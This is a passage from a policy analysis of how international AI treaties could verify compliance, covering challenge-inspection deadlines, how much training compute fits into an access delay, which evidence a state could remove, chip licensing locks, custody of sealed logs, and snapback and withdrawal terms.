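### What the proposals say about suspected sites

The proposal with the most specific access terms comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three limits on computation:

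- The treaty prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It prohibits further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.
- Runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The draft measures computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Inspectors would have continuous access to these facilities, backed by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. An access deadline therefore matters mainly for sites that a government has not declared.

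For those places, the draft allows challenge inspections. Any member state may request one, but an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, must approve it by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accused country and the requesting country must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

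The MIRI draft's 24 hours start when the Council calls for an inspection, so they correspond only to the last three days of the JCPOA's procedure, when Iran had to carry out what the other members advised. The draft sets no deadline for the Council to decide. A government that first raises its concern through the draft's dispute process must also wait for the accused country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The accused country would then have about six days' warning, plus however long the Council took to decide.

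Other proposals are less specific about access. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

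Each of the six layers is meant to confirm compliance on its own, so that the others still work if one fails. The summary of the layers includes no deadline for reaching a suspected site.

The summary in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) doesn't either. They point out that most technical methods need years of development and that physical access can often substitute for them until then. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

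In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found challenge inspections in six, including all three described above. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other, or what should happen after someone finds a violation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

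### How much computing fits into the delay

The computation an operator can do during a delay is the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice, times the number of seconds. Suppose a hidden data centre has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. In 24 days (2,073,600 seconds), the chips would perform about 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

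That is more than 80 times the MIRI draft's limit and about four times the training compute of GPT-4, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An operator would need about 1,200 chips to reach just 10²⁴ FLOP in 24 days.

Chips have become faster since the H100, so the table also includes one that performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers, and this figure is a round assumption for training at lower precision on 2026 hardware. The last row uses about 89 days, the length of the JCPOA's full process from a written request to the return of sanctions.

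| Delay | FLOP from 100,000 chips | Chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP from 100,000 faster chips | Faster chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 28,900 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,800 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4,100 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 830 |
| 24 days | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 240 |
| 89 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 325 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 65 |

Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 chips, so 240 of the faster chips would fit in four racks. Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic and 50% utilisation for the H100, which is more pessimistic than the table's assumptions. They calculate that 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 11.7 days, so about 490 could do it in 24 days.

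An operator could break the limit on further training with even less hardware. Under the table's assumptions, 121 of the slower chips could add 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model in 24 days. This may be the most worrying case, because many powerful models are already public, so the operator would not have to train one from scratch.

A much higher limit on training would make the same delay far less dangerous. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. An operator would need about 1.2 million of the slower chips, or 240,000 of the faster ones, to reach that limit in 24 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might be able to hide a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. In 24 days, a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s could do 80 times as much training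 as the MIRI draft allows, but only a twelfth of 10²⁷ FLOP. Negotiators would therefore have to choose the access deadline and the training limit together.

Any fixed deadline would also become less protective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as training methods improve. If that continued, 400 chips next year could do in 24 days what takes 1,200 chips now. The MIRI draft would restrict research to slow this trend, but its authors expect some progress to continue.

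All these figures assume that the training run starts on the day of the request. A deadline limits only the computation done after the request, so if an operator had been training for months and needed only a few more hours to finish, as might happen, even a one-day deadline would not prevent the violation.

A few weeks arguably matter less than the table suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which the weaker one secretly resumes development. It would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A 24-day access procedure would use up 7% of the leader's time to respond in the first case and 14% in the second. The months that passed before anyone became suspicious of the site would usually matter more than those 24 days, but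 an 89-day procedure would use up half of the shorter period.

In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after month 18.9, when the time left to respond becomes too short for affordable monitoring to deter cheating. The example assumes no delay between finding a violation and acting on it. If 24 days of arguing over access counted as a delay, the date would move up from month 18.9 to about month 15 or 16, judging from the catch-up times Gan reports. An 89-day delay would move it up to about month 7 or 8. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the size of the shift is more informative than the dates.

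### What an operator could remove before inspectors arrive

Some kinds of evidence at a data centre last far longer than others. The times in this table are rough inferences from the physical nature of each kind.

| Evidence | How quickly it could disappear | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training code and activity logs | Minutes to hours | What the chips computed |
| Chips and racks | Days for a small cluster, weeks or more for a very large one | That a cluster existed, and how powerful it was |
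| Power and cooling equipment | Months | That the site could have run many chips |
| Electricity and purchase records held by other organisations | Years, unless the government controls those organisations | When the site used power, and who bought chips |

Model weights are the easiest evidence to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of 25 gigabits per second, an operator could send the file elsewhere in about 11 minutes and then overwrite the original, so no deadline that inspectors could realistically meet would protect evidence that can be sent this way. The MIRI draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving a suspected site, but its terms for challenge inspections don't mention the data connection.

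Chips take longer to remove, but a small cluster is portable. Koopmanschap and Barten note that equipment with the power of 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container, so the 1,200-chip cluster from the calculation would fill about 12 containers. A government that had prepared for an inspection could probably load the chips onto trucks within a few days, and might keep them in containers from the start for that reason. If inspectors later found the chips in another building, they could ask why nobody had declared them, but the chips would carry no permanent trace of the training run.

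Large sites are much harder to disguise than small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. Very large sites also need heavy transmission lines, and burying them would require visible construction work. Koopmanschap and Barten report that software for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that.

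However, heavy equipment doesn't prove that a building was used for AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. An operator with 24 days could take out the AI chips, install mining machines and present the building as a mine. Inspectors might reasonably doubt the story, but they would need other evidence to disprove it.

Purchase records could help, because only a few companies make advanced chips. A government could order a state-owned electricity company to alter its records, but it could not order a foreign chip maker to do so. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The MIRI draft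 estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A government could build many small hidden clusters from that many chips.

From this, it is possible to sort violations by whether a 24-day delay would hide them. It would probably hide:

- an undeclared cluster of a few hundred chips, or perhaps a thousand or two
- the purpose of a training run at a site with no independent records
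- extra training of an existing model
- the transfer of finished weights to another country.

The delay before inspectors get access would probably not let an operator hide a site with tens of thousands of chips, or the absence of a large number of chips that inspectors had already counted at a declared data centre. A prohibited run at a declared site would also be hard to hide if someone outside the operator's control had recorded the chips' activity all along.

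The MIRI draft requires countries to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, so inspectors who found 200 undeclared chips could prove a violation without establishing what anyone had done with them. This gives inspectors a good reason to arrive before the racks are removed, even if the files were deleted long before.

### Choosing a clock that protects the evidence

The JCPOA's 24-day clock started only after an exchange of questions that had no time limit. The same arrangement would be worse for AI, because the operator would learn from the first question which building to empty. The clock should start with the first message that identifies the site, and inspectors could still ask for an explanation on their way there. This recommendation is inferred from how long the evidence lasts, and it goes further than the MIRI draft, which sets no deadline for the Council's decision. The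 draft lets a government request an inspection without first using the dispute process, so a government could avoid giving five days' warning.

A shorter limit would have to be based on the time needed to move racks, since no limit is short enough to prevent files from being deleted. One to three days seems about right for clusters of about a thousand chips. Travel need not be an obstacle at declared sites, which Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors should be able to reach within 12 hours from a major airport. A secret site could be far more remote, but if it needed more than a little electricity, it would probably be near a grid or a power station.

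Negotiators could also require a freeze, in which the chips stop running and nobody removes equipment or erases data until the inspection is over. The MIRI draft requires part of this at declared sites, where operators must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Extending that rule to suspected sites, and disconnecting them from outside networks, is again an inference. The freeze would not recover weights that an operator had already sent elsewhere, but it would stop a training run from finishing during a dispute over access.

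Enforcing a freeze from outside would be easiest at large sites. If a 100-megawatt data centre shut down, its heat output would fall sharply, and satellites could probably detect the change. They would be much less likely to detect the shutdown of a dozen containers of servers. At a small site, officials would need to be at the gate, as the MIRI draft allows, and even then they could not tell whether someone inside was wiping the drives.

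A freeze would also be expensive for an innocent operator. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips had a useful life of four years, leaving them idle for 24 days would waste about $50 million, not counting lost business. A one-day freeze would waste about $2 million. A rival could also abuse long freezes, since twenty 24-day inspections a year would add up to 480 days, enough to keep one data centre closed all year. A freeze is therefore practical only with a short deadline or some penalty for repeated baseless accusations.

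Sealed logs would preserve evidence that could disappear before inspectors arrived, however short the deadline. Equipment at a declared data centre would record the chips' activity continuously, and nobody could open the records unless a dispute arose. Several researchers have proposed parts of such a system. Baker and colleagues describe chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from data that can later confirm whether a record is genuine, without revealing the data in advance.

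Iran's control over the IAEA's camera recordings suggests that the inspected side should not be the only one holding such logs. At an AI site, each side would need its own encrypted copy, which could be decrypted only if both agreed or if an agreed trigger, such as a refused inspection, released the key. This arrangement is also an inference, and it would be difficult to build because each side would suspect the other of trying to break the encryption. Sealed logs also would not help with undeclared sites, where no such equipment would be installed.

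The last design choice is how to treat a refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that other governments could presume a serious violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The presumption was weak in Iran's case, since the IAEA's Board took years to find Iran in non-compliance. With a written rule, governments would not need to argue over whether a particular refusal was a violation.

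Some refusals would be innocent, however. A government might be protecting a code-breaking centre or a weapons laboratory, and after the attacks on Iran it might fear that inspectors' reports would help someone choose targets. If a refusal immediately brought the harshest penalty, other governments would hesitate to request inspections, as the Bipartisan Policy Center feared under the JCPOA. The MIRI draft also includes milder steps, such as extra monitoring, giving up AI hardware and sanctions. A sensible rule would treat a closed site as containing undeclared chips and start with a mild penalty, such as counting the suspected chips against what the country may own elsewhere.

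### When the accused country has a veto

Five of the JCPOA's eight participants could outvote Iran, but a treaty between the United States and China would have no such majority. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory, and the 24-hour deadline would then never start. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless a large majority objects, but they reversed that voting rule.

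They had an understandable reason, arguing that no AI agreement will work without both countries and that neither is likely to join a body that can outvote it on national security. They also expect each country to rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies, and the treaty's technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both. Even so, a right to inspect is weak if it depends on the suspect's consent, because the suspect would most readily agree to inspections of sites with nothing to hide, where they are least needed.

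The simplest alternative is to drop the vote. Each country could carry out a fixed number of inspections a year in the other's territory without permission. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to something similar in nuclear arms control. Scher and colleagues note that the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms made the two countries responsible for verification, and that START I involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But those inspections mostly took place at declared military sites, so they are a less certain precedent for entering any building on suspicion.

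A quota would discourage frivolous requests, because each wasted inspection would leave one fewer for a serious lead. The MIRI draft's figure of 20 a year looks reasonable for this purpose but is far too small for random searches. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 drawing more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would therefore need whistleblowers, purchase records or intelligence to choose sites, much as William Tobey argued about Iran.

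Inspections can be worthwhile without catching every violation. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating a bad bet, because a country that was caught would lose the benefits of the pause. But a country that cheated anyway in that example would still succeed 68% of the time. Governments that regard a single secret training run as a mortal danger would want a much higher chance of timely discovery.

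Negotiators could also add members to the Council, which the MIRI draft allows, and replace consensus with a majority vote. But members would probably vote with their allies, as they would have in the JCPOA's Joint Commission. Washington and Beijing would each try to fill the extra seats with friendly governments, and neutral governments would come under heavy pressure before every vote.

Reciprocity would help here, although it could not in Iran, which had no right to inspect the countries inspecting it. If China refused an American inspection, the United States could refuse the next Chinese one. The risk of losing access to the other's buildings would give both governments a reason to admit inspectors in ordinary cases. But a government hiding a large training run might accept that loss to keep inspectors out.

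If the Council is deadlocked, the MIRI draft still allows any member with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes. The Council would review them afterwards, but the same veto could block any judgement. A government could therefore be allowed to bomb a building it had been unable to inspect. The draft says such action should be a last resort and normally follow sanctions and other pressure. A right to inspect without a vote would give governments a way to check their suspicions before that point.

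### Protecting trade secrets and military secrets

A company's model weights may be worth billions of dollars, and its training methods could help a rival country catch up. Data centres also hold private information about customers, and some run military or intelligence work. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not this security risk.

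Managed access, which the Additional Protocol already allows at sensitive places, would be relatively easy if inspectors only had to find out whether an undeclared cluster exists. They would need to enter the building, count the chips and perhaps check serial numbers, but not log in, read code or copy files. Staff could cover screens and labels before the inspectors enter. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective for checking where chips are, but invasive. It rates remote video inspection as moderately effective and intrusive mainly during setup. Video could suit routine checks at declared sites, but an operator who controlled the building could steer the camera away from a hidden room.

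Finding out what the chips computed is much harder to do without exposing secrets. The MIRI draft allows different rules for sensitive facilities, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. At monitored training runs, inspectors could examine data under supervision but could not remove storage devices. Such rules reduce the risk of theft, though an expert who reads a rival's training code may remember the important parts.

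Negotiators could avoid some of this by agreeing on a measurement that would give inspectors the information they need and little else. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz warn that there is no comparable physical test for whether an AI system will turn out to be harmful.

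That warning applies most strongly to rules about a model's abilities. A rule about the number of chips or the amount of computation is closer to the missile case, because chips take up space, use electricity and exchange data. Researchers have suggested several measurements of this kind:

- Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about its work.
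- Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. They could still answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run spread over many groups.
- They also discuss rerunning part of a declared job in a data centre that both countries trust, to check that the operator described it honestly.

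None of these is ready to settle a dispute between two hostile governments. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone could tell prohibited work from permitted work if a state was trying to disguise it. They call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers substantially improve them. For now, an inspector could reliably count the chips in a room, but would have to look at sensitive files to learn what the chips had been used for.

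## How reversible concessions would work in an AI agreement

Iran could stop applying the Additional Protocol by sending a letter, but it would probably have needed years to replace the core of the Arak reactor. Concessions on AI would vary at least as widely in how hard they are to reverse. A company could restart a paused training run within hours, but a country that destroyed its AI chips could not reverse that concession if it could neither make nor buy new ones.

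### How fast a state could undo each concession

The table lists the concessions roughly in order of how quickly they can be undone, fastest first. Most of the times are rough judgements because few estimates have been published.

| Concession | What undoing it takes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting inspectors | Turning them away | Immediate |
| Pausing a training run | Restarting from the last saved copy of the model | Hours to days |
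| Installing cameras, power meters and network monitors | Unplugging or removing them | Hours to days |
| Moving chips to declared sites | Taking them to another building with power and cooling | Days for a small cluster, months for a large one |
| Placing chips in a third country | Persuading the host to release them, or replacing them | Months to years |
| Using chips that need regular authorisation | Defeating the lock, or replacing the chips | Days if engineers know of a flaw, otherwise perhaps years |
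| Handing over or destroying chips | Buying or making new ones | Months for a large producer, years for most others |
| Closing chip factories as well | Rebuilding the industry | A decade or more |

The times for inspectors and monitors fit what Iran did at Karaj in 2021 and with the cameras in 2022. The last figure comes from the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives countries 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared sites. The draft also requires countries to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any AI chips. This would make a secret move a violation, but it wouldn't make the move take longer.

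A company that pauses also gives up less than it seems to, because it keeps its chips and staff. Unless the pause covers research, the staff can keep improving their methods, and the company can resume from a better position.

Destroying chips is more durable, but how much more depends on how quickly the country can make new ones. A country that destroyed a million chips could replace them in ten months if it made 100,000 a month, but would need more than eight years if it made 10,000. Better training methods would shorten both times. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling to a third each year, a country that destroyed two thirds of its chips could train equally capable models a year later without making any new chips. Besides restricting research, the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council cap chip production, so that no country can build up a surplus and then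 leave.

Revealing where its chips are is one concession a government can't undo. It can move the chips later, but other governments will still know what they learned.

### Anthropic's training delay

One company has already made a small concession of the quickest kind. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company, which makes the Claude models, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision.

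The delay moved pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also wrote that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

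The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. Its model's median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The main reason for the small effect is probably that Anthropic's other research continued.

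Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland predicts that keeping up this wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. On these estimates, a two-week wait that recurs with every model slows automation more than a single six-week delay does. Negotiators who counted only the days of a pause could badly misjudge how much the other side had given up.

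Anthropic could reverse either step without telling anyone. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They might notice a reversal, but a rival government would want evidence from its own people. Earlier in the year, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after what Kahn (2026) called the Hugging Face hack. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

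Unlike Iran's concessions, Anthropic's delay did not depend on what its rivals did, so a dispute with one of them would not automatically end it. But for the same reason, the delay did not commit other companies to anything.

### Chips that stop when cooperation stops

When inspectors took down Iran's cameras in 2022, other governments lost information, but Iran kept enriching uranium with no loss of capacity. Some researchers want AI chips to work differently, so that a state that ends its cooperation also loses the use of its chips.

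Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include one such mechanism, offline licensing, in their plan for a global "pause button". It resembles prepaid credit, and a simple version could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and stores on it the public keys of the bodies that may authorise it. A public key lets the chip check a digital signature but doesn't let anyone forge one.
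2. Those bodies sign a licence for that chip, allowing a certain amount of computing.
3. The operator loads the licence, from a portable drive if necessary, so the chip needs no connection to the outside world.
4. The chip checks the signatures and counts down as it works. When the credit runs out, it stops until it receives a new licence. A serial number prevents the operator from loading an old licence twice.

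Scher and colleagues describe a treaty arrangement in which new chips would need licences approved by several countries to keep running. If one country withdrew, the others could stop approving its licences.

The size of each licence matters because a state could expel inspectors and then use any remaining credit. At the speed assumed earlier for the slower chips, 100,000 of them would reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about seven hours. A week's remaining credit would allow 24 times that much computation. Licences lasting only a few hours would prevent this, but any delay in renewing them would shut down ordinary services.

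Counting operations also can't distinguish training from answering users' questions, since both use large amounts of computing. A better lock would also limit the connections between chips, as with the "fixed sets" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Leftover credit would then be of little use for a large training run.

#### How close the hardware is

Existing chips do not have these locks, but engineers might be able to add something similar. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, saves snapshots of its memory and controls which other chips it can reach. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it destroys the chip. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

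A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the security features that chips would need. They adopted an estimate that a version able to resist a capable state would take two to five more years, arriving between late 2027 and late 2030. Weaker versions might take only months. They hoped that retrofitting could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. By these estimates, governments negotiating in December 2026 could not yet rely on such locks against each other.

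Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, also depends on monitoring hardware. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first of this hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

#### Flaws, keys and old chips

A state trying to defeat the lock would own the chips and could take thousands of them apart in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart worry most about someone extracting the secret key that a chip uses to prove its location. With licences, an attacker might instead disable the signature check, reset the counter or steal the key that signs the licences. One successful attack could unlock every chip of the same design.

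Untrusted suppliers are another problem, which Baker and colleagues list among the severe security challenges for features built into chips. China might suspect an American designer of leaving a hidden off switch, and the United States would have the same fear about Chinese chips.

The two governments would have to agree on who holds the signing keys. If every licence needs both an American and a Chinese signature, either government can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If shutdown orders need both signatures instead, a country that breaks the agreement can keep its chips running by withholding its own. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, which guards against abuse but makes enforcement easier to block.

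A compromise would give keys to the United States, China and three other countries, and require signatures from any three of the five for a licence. China would sign for its own chips and need two more signatures, so the United States could cut it off only by persuading two of the other three countries to refuse. The accused country would have no veto, but those three countries would come under much the same pressure as the swing voters in the JCPOA's Joint Commission.

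Old chips may be the hardest problem for a strict limit on training. Baker and colleagues say insecure ones may need replacing. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects. But 1% of the roughly 20 million leading AI chips is still about 200,000. Under Plan A, the open projects would keep advancing, so a hidden project might well fall behind. The MIRI draft would stop the open projects, which would make hidden chips much more dangerous.

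### Who should hold the logs

Iran controlled the IAEA's camera recordings after February 2021, which shows the risk of leaving the only copy of an AI site's logs with the inspected state. Other ways of storing the logs solve different parts of this problem.

| Who holds the logs | Could the inspected state delete them? | Could it keep them closed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspected state | Yes | Yes | The other side learns only what the state chooses to release |
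| A third party, in readable form | No | No | A leak could expose trade or military secrets |
| Both sides, in encrypted form, with two keys that must be used together | No | Yes | A deadlock leaves the logs closed |
| Both sides, in encrypted form, with any two of three keys enough | No | Only if the third key holder agrees | Both sides will put pressure on the third key holder |

Joint keys would have prevented Iran from destroying the evidence, but Iran could still have refused to open the recordings. The three-key version fixes this by giving each government one key and a neutral body the third, so the inspecting side could open the logs with the neutral body's help. The neutral body could not read anything on its own, so the governments would have to trust it to judge disputes fairly but not to guard their secrets.

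Storing copies abroad would also protect the record from accidents and sabotage. At Karaj, the footage from the destroyed camera was lost because no copy existed elsewhere. AI chips exchange far too much data to send it all abroad, but a data centre could send short fingerprints of the data every few minutes and keep the full record on site. If the record later went missing, the fingerprints would prove it had existed but not what it contained. The agreement should therefore treat a missing record as a violation.

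A country could open a log to inspection without letting foreign officials read it. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme that would put narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and have a separate, mutually verified data centre run privacy-preserving computations. That centre could check whether the logs match the declared work and report only the result. Both governments would still have to trust the equipment that makes the logs, because encryption doesn't detect false records.

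Negotiators could also link the logs to the licences, so that a chip received its next licence only after both sides had the latest log. A state that stopped the monitoring could not then keep computing for long. The JCPOA had no such link, since Iran's centrifuges could run without the cameras. Linking logs to licences is an inference from the two proposals, and its weakness is that an ordinary network fault could look like a refusal to share the logs. A grace period of about a day would help, but it would also allow a day of unmonitored training at a large site.

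### What could serve as snapback

The JCPOA's snapback procedure let a single participant restore UN sanctions without facing a veto. The MIRI draft has no equivalent, because the United States or China could use its Executive Council veto to block any penalty against itself. Either government could still impose its own sanctions.

Snapback also needs a benefit that other governments can take away, which in Iran's case was relief from sanctions. In an AI agreement, withdrawing the possible benefits would put much more pressure on a country that imports its chips than on one that makes them.

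| Penalty | When it takes effect | Country that imports its chips | Country that makes its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring export limits on chips | Over several years, as existing chips age | Strong | Weak |
| Restoring export limits on chip-making machines and parts | Over months or years | Little extra effect | Strong only while it depends on foreign suppliers |
| Cutting access to shared computing | Within hours | Strong if it rents most of its computing | Weak |
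| Refusing to renew chip licences | When the current licence runs out | Strong if the lock holds | No effect on chips made without a lock |
| Protective actions | Hours to weeks | Can disable known sites | Can disable known sites and factories, with a higher risk of war if the country is a major power |

Export limits are the most familiar of these tools, and the chip industry is concentrated enough to make them work. Scher and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They also note that China is developing its own supply chain. As that supply chain grows, the threat of restoring export limits weakens.

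The MIRI draft would normally allow chip sales between members but would require the Council's consensus for any sale of chip-making machines. A chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer, and a country could join the agreement, build up an industry and then leave. Easing the limits on machines would be a poor basis for snapback, because a government can stop further deliveries but can't recover the machines it has already sold.

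Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." That would preserve American leverage. But if the United States never lifted the controls, it could not reimpose them if China broke a promise, and China would have less reason to make one.

Access to shared computing is the fastest benefit to withdraw. The MIRI draft's notes suggest that members could bar outsiders from renting their chips or using their AI models over the internet. This would immediately affect a small country that relied on foreign data centres, but China has its own and would lose much less.

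Licences have a similar gap, because a country with its own factories could make chips without locks. The MIRI draft would put monitors in chip factories and halt production wherever monitoring wasn't possible, but a country leaving the agreement could expel the monitors. If its factories made 10,000 chips a month, four days of output would supply the roughly 1,200 chips needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 24 days. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the country would need 1.2 million chips to reach it in the same time, or ten years of output. Refusing licences to a chip-making country is therefore a serious penalty only if the agreement's limit on training is high.

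If the United States or China broke the agreement, the most likely penalty is that the other would resume training. Either could do this without a vote or anyone's help, and the prospect might deter a government that wanted the pause to last. But if both governments had paused because they thought the technology was dangerous, resuming training would bring back the danger they had agreed to avoid.

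Negotiators could still borrow snapback's most useful feature, which is that relief ends unless someone acts to continue it. For example, governments could issue chip export permits for three months at a time. If China turned inspectors away, the United States could let the permits lapse without anyone's consent. Because the effect would be gradual, the United States might be more willing to use this penalty than one that ended the whole agreement.

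### Leaving the agreement

Iran gave eight days' notice before it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the draft, a country may leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. During the 12 months, it would have to send its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad into Council-approved custody or make them permanently unusable.

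Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found and would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A government that wanted to race ahead would have little reason to spend its last year in the agreement destroying the chips it needed. It might never give notice of withdrawal, just as Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 while remaining in its safeguards agreement.

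The exit terms could also discourage countries from joining. Iran could leave the JCPOA and keep its centrifuges, but a country leaving the MIRI agreement would be expected to give up most of its AI industry, including data centres where no violation had occurred.

The draft's rule that operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify would not help much after a government has expelled the inspectors, because nobody could confirm from inside the building that the chips are off.

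The draft's notes list stronger options, including licences that need several countries' approval and "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Countries could also place data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy the chips if the owner withdrew. Plan A would do this by putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

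Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Canada and Mongolia would have interests of their own. He also argues that data centres designed to be easy to destroy would invite seizure, sabotage or a hasty attack during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence works partly because some missiles would survive a first strike, so neither side has to rush to fire. A government that expected to lose its data centres would have a reason to use them or disable its rival's before that happened.

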